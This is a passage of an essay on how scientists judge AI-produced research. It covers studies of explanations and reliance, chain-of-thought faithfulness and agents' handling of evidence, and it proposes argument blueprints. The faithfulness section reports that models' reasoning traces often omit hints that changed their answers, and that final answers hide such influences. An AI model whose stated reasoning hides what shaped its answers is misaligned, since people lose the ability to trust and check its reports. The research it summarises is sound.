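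Scientists who have the illusion of exploratory breadth believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis, when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. Messeri and Crockett compare this to the rise of online studies in the social sciences. Questionnaires are easy to run online, so researchers began to rely more on what people said about themselves and less on observing their behaviour. Requiring a data file and a script for every claim could have a similar effect, because it favours questions that produce data files.

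An AI tool reflects its training data and the people who built it. Scientists who believe that it has no point of view, or that it can represent every point of view, are under the illusion of objectivity. For example, a research group that replaces human participants with simulated ones may think it has sampled all of humanity when it has sampled the model's training text.

The evidence for the three illusions is uneven. Experiments support the illusion of explanatory depth, though the ones Messeri and Crockett describe in any detail used online participants or students. The other two are predictions about research communities if AI tools spread, and Messeri and Crockett present them as risks. They also argue that better models will not remove the illusions. This seems right for explanatory depth, because a reader can overestimate how well she has understood an entirely correct explanation.

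### Explanations that let people check advice

Researchers were testing how explanations affect people's use of AI advice well before chatbots became common. In a typical experiment, an AI recommends an answer, sometimes with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. The researchers hoped explanations would help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. The person and the AI together might then do better than either alone, a result researchers call complementary performance.

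*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) tested this on three datasets, with tasks that included judging the sentiment of a text and solving logic problems. Earlier studies had found that explanations helped only when the AI was better than the people it advised. Anything that makes people defer to a better AI raises their scores, so Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as their participants. Participants working with the AI did better than either did alone, but the explanations added nothing to that improvement. They made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

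Other experiments had found that explanations did help. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) tried to account for the difference by arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice. Its main example is a maze. If an AI says only that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, a person must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall, which, as with factoring, is much easier than finding the answer.

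The drawing helps with only one of the two possible answers, since a path that crosses a wall does not prove that no other path exists. Nor does a path to the recommended exit show which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would fail to produce complementary performance, while one that showed the shortest path to each exit would succeed.

Fok and Weld contrast the maze with an AI that judges whether a film review is positive and highlights the words that influenced it most. Suppose it highlights praise for the special effects and calls the review positive, but the reviewer concluded that the film was terrible. The highlights accurately show what influenced the AI, and a person who looks only at them will probably agree with it. To check its answer, she has to read the whole review, which is the task she started with. Fok and Weld care less about whether the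 highlights reveal how the AI really reached its answer, a property called faithfulness, than about whether she can use them to catch a mistake.

Fok and Weld list 29 experimental tests from earlier studies. The explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation in five of these tests, and all five found complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 tests found it, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence achieved it too.

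The maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) was one of the five successes. Fok and Weld report that showing the path made checking faster on average, and the study suggests that an explanation does not have to establish whether an answer is correct as long as it makes checking easy enough. An adviser whose answers people can verify may be useful even if it is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80% of images correctly and an AI that classifies only 10% correctly. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she can accept those answers, classify the rest herself and reach 82%.

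The striking pattern in these 29 tests is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification after the results had come out, so they may have classified some borderline cases in a way that suited their theory. There were also only five successes. A fairer test would classify new explanations before running the experiments, and the prediction about the three exits could be tested this way.

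### When the explanation is a paragraph of prose

Many of these experiments used specialised models that highlighted words or ranked the factors behind a prediction. Language models produce connected prose, which is closer to what a research agent gives a scientist.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions, from school to professional level, and others saw trivia. The researchers picked questions on which the models varied widely in confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

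The model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than the participants' estimates did. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the model's confidence was higher for the correct answer about 75% to 78% of the time. For the estimates of participants who read the model's ordinary explanations, this happened 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model's probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, but its explanations conveyed little of it. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also tended to think the model was more accurate than it was.

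In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how confident they sounded. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest were single sentences such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Participants had more confidence in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They did so 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the single sentence, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference between the two.

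The wording had a larger effect. Participants were less confident when the explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses in which this wording happened to match the model's own confidence. In that subset, participants were better at judging which answers to trust, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because most of them did not know enough to find the right answer when they doubted the model's. This is compatible with Fok and Weld's thesis, since "I am not sure" does not help a reader verify the answer. But a scientist who learns which of 40 answers are doubtful knows which ones to check, and this benefit would not appear in a test that asked her to decide on the spot.

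Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of an explanation from that of links to sources. In a preregistered experiment, they gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, and half of Theta's answers were correct. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The first two rows of the table give the results. The last two are calculated from the first two, assuming that people would react the same way to an AI that was right more often.

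| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who agreed with a correct answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Participants who agreed with a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Participants' accuracy if the AI is right half the time | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Participants' accuracy if the AI is right nine times in ten | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

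Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong, as Bansal and colleagues had found with older systems. Sources made them more likely to agree with correct answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Without sources, explanations of correct answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers averaged 5.51, so how well justified an answer seemed to readers did not indicate whether it was true.

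People's agreement with an answer was also a poor indicator of whether it was correct. With an explanation alone, people agreed with 78.2% of correct answers and 82.8% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.94. With sources alone, the ratio was 1.08. These ratios are unusually low because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible from the start. People would probably do better on ordinary questions, but a scientific result that contradicts intuition may be more like the questions in the experiment.

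Whether explanations help people use AI well depends on how often the AI is right. If Theta is right half the time, participants do best with sources alone. If it is right nine times in ten, explanations raise accuracy by about nine points over the bare answer and help more than sources alone, because they lead people to accept more advice, most of which is correct. An explanation alone becomes better than sources alone when the AI is right about three quarters of the time. But a reader who accepts more advice, right or wrong, does well only while the AI is reliable, and she may learn too late that it has become less so.

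The benefit of sources was modest, which is consistent with how rarely participants used them. They clicked on at least one link in only 22% to 28% of the cases where they had any. In written comments, 45 participants said they rejected Theta's answer when the linked pages contradicted it, which is the kind of verification Fok and Weld have in mind. Others found an answer more credible just because it came with links, which can be dangerous if the links are bad. The sources in the experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but some of the AI-written papers that Meng and colleagues checked had invented references. Readers who trust citations without opening them would be no safer with such a paper than with one that had no references.

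The participants in both studies were members of the public recruited online, not scientists reading research reports, and many of the questions were trivia. A specialist reading about her own subject should do better, because she knows things that the explanation leaves out. The results may apply more directly to a scientist who uses AI outside her field. Messeri and Crockett cite evidence that people trust AI more outside their own field, even though they are less likely to notice there when a result is too good to be true. The models in both studies are now several generations old, and newer ones would probably get more of the questions right. Trusting the newer models would then lead to fewer mistakes on average, but people may not have become better at recognising the errors that remain.

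Explanations did help when they contradicted themselves. This happened in three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers, and participants relied on those three less than on the other nine or on wrong answers with no explanation. For example, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. A reader given only the answer "yes" would not have seen this contradiction. A model that contradicts itself less often may leave its readers with fewer chances to notice that it is wrong.

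## Whether a model's stated reasoning has to be its real reasoning

An AI's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, though readers tend to assume it does. When the hypothetical research agent writes that the additive keeps the catalyst particles apart, that idea may not be what led to the recommendation. Whether this matters depends on what "reasoning" means.

A model's "reasoning" can mean the computation that produced the answer, which in a language model is a vast number of arithmetic operations. It can also mean the reasoning trace, which becomes part of the model's input as the model continues. A third meaning is the argument, the evidence and steps that support the answer, regardless of who or what wrote them. Researchers who study faithfulness ask whether the trace matches the computation. A chemist who reruns the agent's script on the yield data is testing the argument,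 and she can do this without knowing anything about the trace or the computation.

### A program that displayed the rules it ran

In DENDRAL, one of the first AI systems for science, the displayed reasoning and the computation were the same thing. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) describes the program, which Feigenbaum, Lederberg and Djerassi developed in 1965. It worked out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, which records the masses of the fragments the molecule breaks into. DENDRAL generated candidate structures and eliminated those that did not fit the spectrum. It followed explicit rules, so a chemist could inspect every step. If it rejected a structure because a rule predicted a fragment that the spectrum lacked, that rule both caused and justified the rejection.

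The rules that a rule-based program displayed could be wrong, but a chemist who thought one was false knew what to change. She can also dispute a sentence in a language model's reasoning trace, but deleting that sentence may not change the answer.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a hint in the question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading features, such as an answer attributed to an authority, to the questions they gave language models. These features shifted the models' answers but did not appear in their written reasoning.

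In Young's version, a model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint and chooses, say, C. It then gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model now answers B, the hint very probably caused the change, and Young checks whether the trace acknowledges it. On a chemistry question, a trace that argues for B on purely chemical grounds might persuade a chemist, but it omits the hint.

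In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young later gave similar hints to 12 models that anyone can download. In the 10,276 cases where a written hint changed the answer, the reasoning traces acknowledged it 69.7% of the time, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

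The share of hints acknowledged in the traces varied widely with the kind of hint. It was 79.4% for hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% for those that cited a professor, and 35.5% for those stating that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. The professor hint is probably the most relevant to scientists, because a chemist who tells an agent that she expects the additive to work has given it a similar hint.

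These percentages depend heavily on how researchers define an acknowledgement. Young classified the same traces in two ways. One method started by searching for keywords, such as mentions of the professor, and counted 97.3% of the professor hints as acknowledged. The other used a language model to judge whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer, and produced the 53.9% figure. The two methods can disagree when a trace mentions the professor and includes a promise to solve the problem independently, but still ends with the professor's answer. DeepSeek-R1's rate also differed between studies, at 74.8% in Young's and 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single rate unless they also know which hints and which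 judge the study used.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint does not make a trace unfaithful, because the test for this wrongly assumes that a model's internal computation can be read off as a step-by-step story. This is a fair objection to demanding a complete account, since any readable text has to omit most of the computation. But omitting a hint that changed the answer would mislead a reader who wanted to know why the model chose B, whether or not the trace counts as unfaithful.

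Many readers never see the trace. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A scientist who reads only the agent's report may miss an influence disclosed in the trace.

### Whether the trace does any work

A trace might omit things and still contain steps the answer depended on. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes traces that are part of the computation from those that justify an answer the model had already reached. Researchers can try to tell them apart by cutting a trace short or altering a step, then checking whether the answer changes. If it does, the model used the text, though it may also have used information the text did not contain.

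Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University doubts that the words in a model's reasoning trace mean much. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he compares traces to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words hardly matter as long as they bring up something useful. His working hypothesis is that models perform "approximate retrieval" from the examples of written reasoning in their training data, and that the trace makes a useful retrieval more likely. His laboratory found that replacing a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not worsen its performance on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could replace readable steps. In another study, between 30% and 60% of the steps in traces for mathematics questions had minimal effect on the answer.

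These experiments show that a trace can help without being a meaningful account of anything, but they do not show that the traces of the best current systems are meaningless. The researchers whom Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative results about what models can do, especially results from smaller open models, may not carry over to the latest commercial ones. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish raw traces. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the company had released the chain of thought behind its 2026 solution to the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in mathematics. According to the magazine, the released text was a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Such a summary is a less faithful record of what the model generated than the original trace, though it may be a better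 argument.

How much a trace contributes to the answer also depends on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still generating the trace. They compared the probes with a second language model that read the text so far and reported whether it had indicated an answer. On a test that consists largely of recall questions, the probes could predict the answer long before the text indicated it. On graduate-level science questions, this gap was smaller.

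Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster the probes improved than the reader. A value near zero means that the text and the internal activity gained information about the answer at about the same pace. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The difference was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227, so the text can still lag behind the internal activity on harder questions. Boppana and colleagues call the early gap performative reasoning. The name may be too strong, since a model that settles on an answer early could be using the remaining text to check it. But stopping as soon as the probe was confident cut up to 80% of the text on the recall questions with similar accuracy, so any checking there mostly left the answer unchanged.

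METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, designed tasks that a model could not do without writing out steps. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), it gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with a clue to the answer. Some clues stated the number, while others had to be decoded, such as one that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. Among 21,272 runs in which the model could not have decoded the clue without writing out its reasoning, METR found only three in which the written reasoning plausibly hid both the clue and the steps of decoding it.

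The result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. A trace passed if it showed every major step in decoding the clue, even if it attributed the numbers to a dream. When METR required the trace to acknowledge the clue, models often failed, including on difficult clues. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues at all, and that prompt may have made them mention the clues more often.

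In METR's other test, which did not depend on how faithfulness is defined, another model saw the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and judged whether the solver had used one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. A trace can therefore be inaccurate about where an idea came from and still give a careful reader enough to work out what happened. Detection was relatively easy in this task, though, because a model that decodes a clue writes something very unlike an honest attempt at the problem. A bias towards the result a chemist hoped for would leave fewer signs in the trace.

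The findings conflict less than they seem to. When an answer takes many steps that a model can't complete internally, the trace usually has to contain them. When the model could have answered without writing anything, or when a single sentence in the question decided the answer, the trace may reveal little about why the model chose it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and Arcuschin (2026) accept that traces are useful for communication and monitoring, but argue that nobody should treat them as explanations of a model without further tests. They sampled 1,000 recent papers about traces and found that about 21.7% depended on the traces being faithful.

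### Discovery and justification

A scientist may not need to know how the model got its answer. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery (how someone arrives at an idea) from the context of justification (the grounds for accepting it). August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accepted the structure because it accounted for the compounds they could make by replacing benzene's hydrogen atoms.

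On this view, if the data and the analysis support the additive, it doesn't matter whether the agent's reasoning trace is faithful, just as it wouldn't matter if a scientist had got the idea from a daydream. The agent could have found the result by careful inference, by retrieving a similar paper or by incoherent reasoning. Rejecting a sound argument because a language model wrote it would be a mistake about evidence.

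Other philosophers hold that the process does matter. Someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right forms a true belief, but few people would say that she knows the time. Reliabilists explain this by saying that a belief is justified only if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Ríos-García and colleagues similarly argue that the process behind a research agent's result determines whether the resulting knowledge is justified, and that an agent that ignores contrary evidence may be right on one problem without being reliable on the next.

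### How agents handled evidence

Their study is the most detailed attempt so far to examine that process. It covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains. Some tasks had a well-defined procedure, such as simulating a material. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying unknown metal ions in a solution by adding reagents and watching for colours and precipitates. One task, like DENDRAL's, was to work out a molecule's structure from spectra. The study combined three models with two simple kinds of scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent.

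The analysis of reasoning used a much smaller set of 626 traces. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, first labelled each step by its role, for example as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a judgement. It then drew arrows between related steps, such as from a hypothesis to the test that addressed it or from evidence to the judgement that used it. The result was a graph of each trace, in which Ríos-García and colleagues could search for patterns:

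| Pattern | What it looks like in the graph | Share of traces |
|---|---|---|
| Belief never updated | No hypothesis leads to a revised one | 71% |
| Evidence ignored | An observation leads to nothing later | 68% |
| Untested claim | A hypothesis has no arrow to a test | 53% |
| Revision after refutation | Evidence leads to a replacement hypothesis | 26% |
| Convergent evidence | Several independent tests address one hypothesis | 7% |

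In one trace, the agent proposed that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had one from three. The agent wrote that the compound was therefore not an isopropyl ester, but then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, on the grounds that simulations can be wrong. In another trace, the agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the correct one, but then guessed structures one at a time without using the list.

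Such cases are damning, but the percentages are harder to interpret. The 68% is the share of traces in which the pattern occurred, not the share of evidence that agents ignored, so a long trace has more chances to be counted. The figure was 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 35% for GPT-OSS-120B, and the study reports that stronger models produced more hypotheses and evidence per trace. The figure was also higher for tasks with a set procedure (82%) than for those that required hypotheses (60%), although agents did best on tasks with a set procedure. The annotation rules treated every message from a tool as evidence, which may include routine confirmations that need no discussion. Also, an agent whose first hypothesis was correct had no reason to revise it. Ríos-García and colleagues write that a human practitioner would adapt to the task, but they report no comparable rates for people.

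The annotator was one of the three models under study. Experts who reviewed 25 of the traces agreed with 95.7% of its annotations, which supports the labels and arrows it produced. But evidence counts as "ignored" when an arrow is missing, and the model was instructed to leave out any arrow it was unsure of. This would tend to raise the rates for ignored evidence and untested claims, and the agreement figure seems to be of little use in judging that effect. The appendix is also inconsistent about how often refutation led to revision. Its text gives 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traces and 1% of GPT-4o's, while its table gives 41% and 21%.

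A more basic difficulty is that the graphs show only what agents wrote. Research on faithfulness has found that a model can be influenced by something its trace never mentions, so an agent could have used an observation without writing that it did. The findings about tests are more reliable, because an agent can't have relied on the result of a second experiment it never ran.

The outcomes of the runs provide evidence that does not depend on interpreting the text. Even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60% on the broadest versions of the ion and spectrum tasks. The chance that an agent would succeed every time fell below 5% within four to six attempts. This is roughly what one would expect from an agent that succeeds half the time, which would have a 6% chance of four independent successes in a row. The drop therefore shows that the agents are unreliable, but it does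 not identify a particular fault in their reasoning. Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents the opening steps of earlier successful runs. One or two steps helped agents build a machine-learning model, but on the ion and spectrum tasks agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

The study attributes these problems more to the models than to the scaffolds. According to its abstract, the base model accounts for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the scaffold for 1.5%. The main text instead assigns the 41.4% to reasoning ability, measured by separate test questions, and the appendix gives 45.2% for the model's identity, with 41.4% as the lower end of the interval. In all three versions, the scaffold accounts for much less. But both scaffolds were simple, so a more elaborate one might still help. The models tested were an August 2024 version of GPT-4o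 and two models from 2025, and newer models may handle evidence better.

### When a check can replace a reliable process

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that, until developers train models on reasoning itself, the knowledge that agents produce "cannot be justified by the process that generated it". Taken literally, this is compatible with Reichenbach, because something other than the process could still justify the result. Their broader claim, that the process determines whether knowledge is justified, goes too far. If an agent guesses that the factors of 8051 are 83 and 97, multiplying them is enough to justify the answer. Similarly, in the isopropyl ester case, a chemist who compared the two spectra would have good reason to doubt the answer without reading the trace.

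Most checks in science are less conclusive than multiplication, so a claim that passes is still more likely to be true if a better process produced it. The imaginary journal's check passes 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones. If half of an agent's claims are true, 95% of those that pass will be true. If only one in 20 is true, half of those that pass will be true. The agent in the isopropyl case could not provide such a check by reviewing its own answer, because it might excuse the discrepancy again.

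Sometimes the argument depends on facts about the process. For example, the chemist can't judge the 4.1-point gain without knowing whether the stirrer really failed in the two excluded runs or the agent dropped them because they spoiled the result. She can't use Reichenbach's distinction to set that question aside as mere discovery. The trace can't settle it, since it could mention a stirrer failure in either case. The bench's log is better evidence because it comes from the instruments rather than the model.

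Other conclusions are impractical to check. Co-Scientist rejected 107 of its 108 strategies against the cancer protein MYC, and no laboratory would test 107 discarded ideas to find out whether one of them was good. Anna Pertl could trust those rejections only as far as she trusted how the agent had made them. The same is true when a doctor or an engineer has to act on a prediction before anyone can test it.

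Even then, a reliabilist could find out whether the process is reliable without a faithful trace, by measuring how often it gives the right answer on problems with known answers. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, seems to work although nobody knows what statistical associations it uses. A reliabilist could accept its predictions on that record, without requiring it to form and revise hypotheses as a careful scientist does. The graphs of agents' reasoning therefore matter to her mainly as a clue to when the agents will fail.

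A model's track record is a good guide to how it will do on a new problem only if the old problems were similar. In the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, the leading agents scored almost perfectly on guided simulations, but those scores would have been a poor guide to how they did with unknown ions. Mitchell wants models to give the right answer for the right reason, partly because that would make them easier to trust in fields where people can't verify the results. Until someone can establish a model's reasons, the nearest substitute is a test that resembles the actual decision. For MYC, researchers could give Co-Scientist strategies that laboratories have already tried against similar proteins and count how many of the successful ones it rejects. The experiments would have to be recent enough that their outcomes were not in the model's training data.

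## Writing down an argument so that others can check it

Since a reasoning trace may not show why a result holds, a reader must rely on the author's written argument to check it. That argument can be hard to find in a scientific paper. Ma suggests that authors write with something like a graph in mind, made up of claims, the evidence for each, the assumptions behind them and the connections between them. A paper puts all this into one reading order, and some of it gets lost. Authors leave out assumptions because listing them would be tedious. They connect two claims with a phrase such as "it follows that" without recording which evidence the step needs. Judging validity is slow largely because each careful reader has to rebuild the graph.

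Sometimes there is no graph to rebuild. Ma points out that an AI system can produce the prose without having worked out the argument. A chemist could spend a day looking for the evidence linking the yield data to the clumping particles when the agent never had any.

Papers also omit practical details. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) checked 23 machine-learning papers against 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing them, and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4%. A clearer argument would not supply a missing program setting, but the figure shows that papers can satisfy their referees while leaving out much of what is needed to reproduce them.

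### Ma's blueprints

Ma proposes that authors publish the graph as a second document, called a blueprint, alongside the paper. Each node in a blueprint has a type, a status and a short label, and the author can attach a longer text. There are seven types:

| Node type | What it contains | Possible statuses |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that the author defends | Draft, stated, supported |
| Evidence | An observation, measurement or citation | Missing, cited, verified |
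| Assumption | A statement that the author takes as given | Given, questioned |
| Definition | The meaning of a term | Draft, stated |
| Question | Something the author has not resolved | Open, answered |
| Risk | A doubt about a particular claim | Noted, addressed, accepted |
| Synthesis | An explanation of how several premises work together | Draft, stated |

Five types of arrow, which Ma calls edges, connect the nodes. A "supports" edge runs from a premise to the claim it backs, and an "expands" edge connects a statement to one that elaborates it. A "contradicts" edge marks a tension between two nodes. An "addresses" edge connects a response to the risk or question it answers, and a "relates" edge marks a connection the author does not want to specify further.

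A blueprint for the invented yield experiment might look like this:

| Node | Type and status | Content | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Claim, supported | Under the tested conditions, the additive raises the yield | |
| E1 | Evidence, verified | Mean yields of 75.4% and 71.3% over 24 runs, in `yields.csv` | Supports S1 |
| A1 | Assumption, given | The stirrer failed in the two excluded runs | Supports S1 |
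| A2 | Assumption, given | The runs with and without the additive were otherwise alike | Supports S1 |
| S1 | Synthesis, stated | If A1 and A2 hold, the additive is the likeliest reason for the difference in E1 | Supports C1 |
| E2 | Evidence, cited | One paper found no gain with a similar catalyst | Contradicts C1 |
| C2 | Claim, supported | The additive works by keeping the catalyst particles apart | Expands C1 |

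The author could add a definition of yield, and an open question about whether the gain would hold in a larger reactor.

Ma's prototype runs about a dozen automatic checks on the structure of a blueprint. Here it would flag C2, which the agent has marked as supported although no edge supports it. Ma regards such a node as an assumption. Other checks look for circular support, for edges that seem to run the wrong way, such as from a claim to its evidence, and for synthesis nodes with only one premise. The author can save and share the blueprint despite the warnings, because the software can't judge the nodes' content. It would not detect that A1 was false, or that the author had left out A2, the assumption that fails if the robot used fresher solvent for the runs with the additive.

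A referee who doubts the exclusions can attach a risk node to C1: "Both excluded runs had low yields, and nothing confirms that the stirrer failed." The author can respond by adding the bench's log as evidence to address the risk, by revising the argument, or by moving C1 from "supported" back to "stated" while the matter is unsettled. If the log shows no fault, the author restores the two runs and C1 loses its support. Anyone who later looks up C1 will find the dispute attached to it. A catalyst specialist could check E2 without reading the rest.

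### Premises that only work together

The synthesis node S1 is needed because E1, A1 and A2 support C1 only when taken together. If each premise had its own edge to C1, each would count as a reason to accept C1 by itself. A referee who refuted A1 would then see two reasons left, even though the argument had failed.

The difference can be large. Suppose that three independent premises each have a 90% chance of being true. If any one of them is enough to establish the claim, the chance that the claim is established is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%. If the claim needs all three, the chance is 0.9³, or about 73%. Ma's blueprint of the position paper uses a synthesis node in this way to join the three premises about the effort of checking.

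Ma also warns that authors can misuse synthesis nodes. Because these nodes contain ordinary prose, an author can put a whole tangled argument into one, and Ma takes heavy use of them as a sign that the argument needs to be broken down further. This advice is hard to follow in experimental science, where data seldom support a claim without assumptions about the collection method. An accurate blueprint of a laboratory paper might need a synthesis node for nearly every claim. Authors discouraged by the warning might draw separate edges instead, which would make their claims look better supported than they are.

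### The model in mathematics

Ma adapted the idea from leanblueprint, a tool by the mathematician Patrick Massot for translating long proofs into the language of the proof assistant Lean. According to Massot (2025), *Coordinating large formalization projects*, the tool's aims include showing contributors what to work on next and producing a roughly bilingual text that links the informal mathematics to the Lean code. Mathematicians write out the proof in small steps and mark which earlier steps each one uses. The software draws the steps as a graph, coloured to show which ones Lean has checked.

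Its best-known use was on the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns how much structure a set must have if adding its members to one another produces few new elements. Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao had proved it in a 33-page paper. *Machine assisted proof* (Tao, 2024) reports that about 20 people then translated the proof into Lean in three weeks. On the day they finished, Tao wrote in an online discussion, *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?* (2023), that many contributors had worked on one small part without necessarily understanding the whole proof, or even working in that area of mathematics. Ma wants checking to be divided in this way in science generally.

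The graph took a lot of work. Tao spent most of his time organising the blueprint and coordinating contributors, and estimated that he wrote only about 5% of the code. Floris van Doorn, who contributed to the Lean proof, said in the same discussion that it is hard to write a proof in enough detail for an outsider to take up a single step. Another participant, Johan Commelin, pointed out that the project attracted so much help partly because it was famous, and an ordinary paper could not count on 20 volunteers.

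Even these experts made mistakes in the graph. Tao reported that the blueprint sometimes omitted standard assumptions or described the dependencies incorrectly. In *LeanArchitect*, Zhu, Monticone and colleagues (2026) later found similar errors when they converted five other projects to a tool that works out the dependencies from the Lean code. One blueprint included a theorem that the proof did not use, and another lacked a connection that it needed.

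Correct connections in the graph can expose mistakes that Lean does not catch. In one project that adopted LeanArchitect, Tao noticed that the AI-generated proof of a lemma used none of the lemmas around it. The lemma was grammatically correct Lean but did not state what the mathematicians had meant. Someone reading the code line by line might have missed this, but the graph showed that the lemma was not connected to the steps that should have led to it.

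An author of an experimental paper would have a harder time than these mathematicians. No program can work out from a laboratory's files which observation justifies which claim, so the author has to draw every edge by hand or check a model's guesses. Ma's blueprints also need risk nodes, which leanblueprint does not, because a claim is marked "supported" when the author considers it settled, whereas Lean checks a step before marking it as proved.

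### Earlier formats

Researchers have tried for years to publish scientific knowledge in a form that programs can use, an effort known as semantic publishing. Ma acknowledges this work and does not claim to have invented the idea. Four well-known formats record different things:

| Format | What it records | What it might contain for the additive |
|---|---|---|
| PROV, from the W3C (2013) | Which activity produced an item, from what, and who was responsible | `compare_yields.py` produced the figure of 4.1 from `yields.csv` |
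| Nanopublication (2010) | One core statement and its provenance | "The additive raises the yield", with the experiment it came from |
| Micropublication (2014) | Claims together with evidence, arguments and annotations | The same statement, linked to the 24 runs and to the paper that found no gain |
| Open Research Knowledge Graph (2019) | The contribution of a paper as structured data | The catalyst, the additive and the yield in separate fields, for comparison with other papers |

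Of the four, micropublications are closest to Ma's blueprints. *Symposium* (2026), a publishing system for communities of AI research agents, builds on them and on a later format derived from them.

Ma believes that earlier efforts stalled largely because authors had to do extra work for nothing in return. This is plausible, but Ma offers no data on how many people used the formats or why others did not. The best support comes from related cases. Ghosh (2025), in *An Intelligent Infrastructure as a Foundation for Modern Science*, describes two shared formats for neuroscience data, the Brain Imaging Data Structure and Neurodata Without Borders. Many tools support them, but researchers still use them inconsistently, which Ghosh blames on weak incentives, steep learning curves and a lack of institutional support. Adoption grew where data repositories encouraged the formats and software could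 check files automatically, but stalled where there was no funding for continuing support. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that journals for negative results have done poorly because they demanded separate, unrewarded work from researchers.

Both accounts concern data and negative results. Arguments are probably harder to record, because two careful authors can agree on a brain scan's file type and date but may disagree about which claim it supports. Ghosh's examples suggest that a free tool with automatic warnings would help blueprints spread, but only if journals or funders also gave authors a reason to use it.

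### Why a log is not enough

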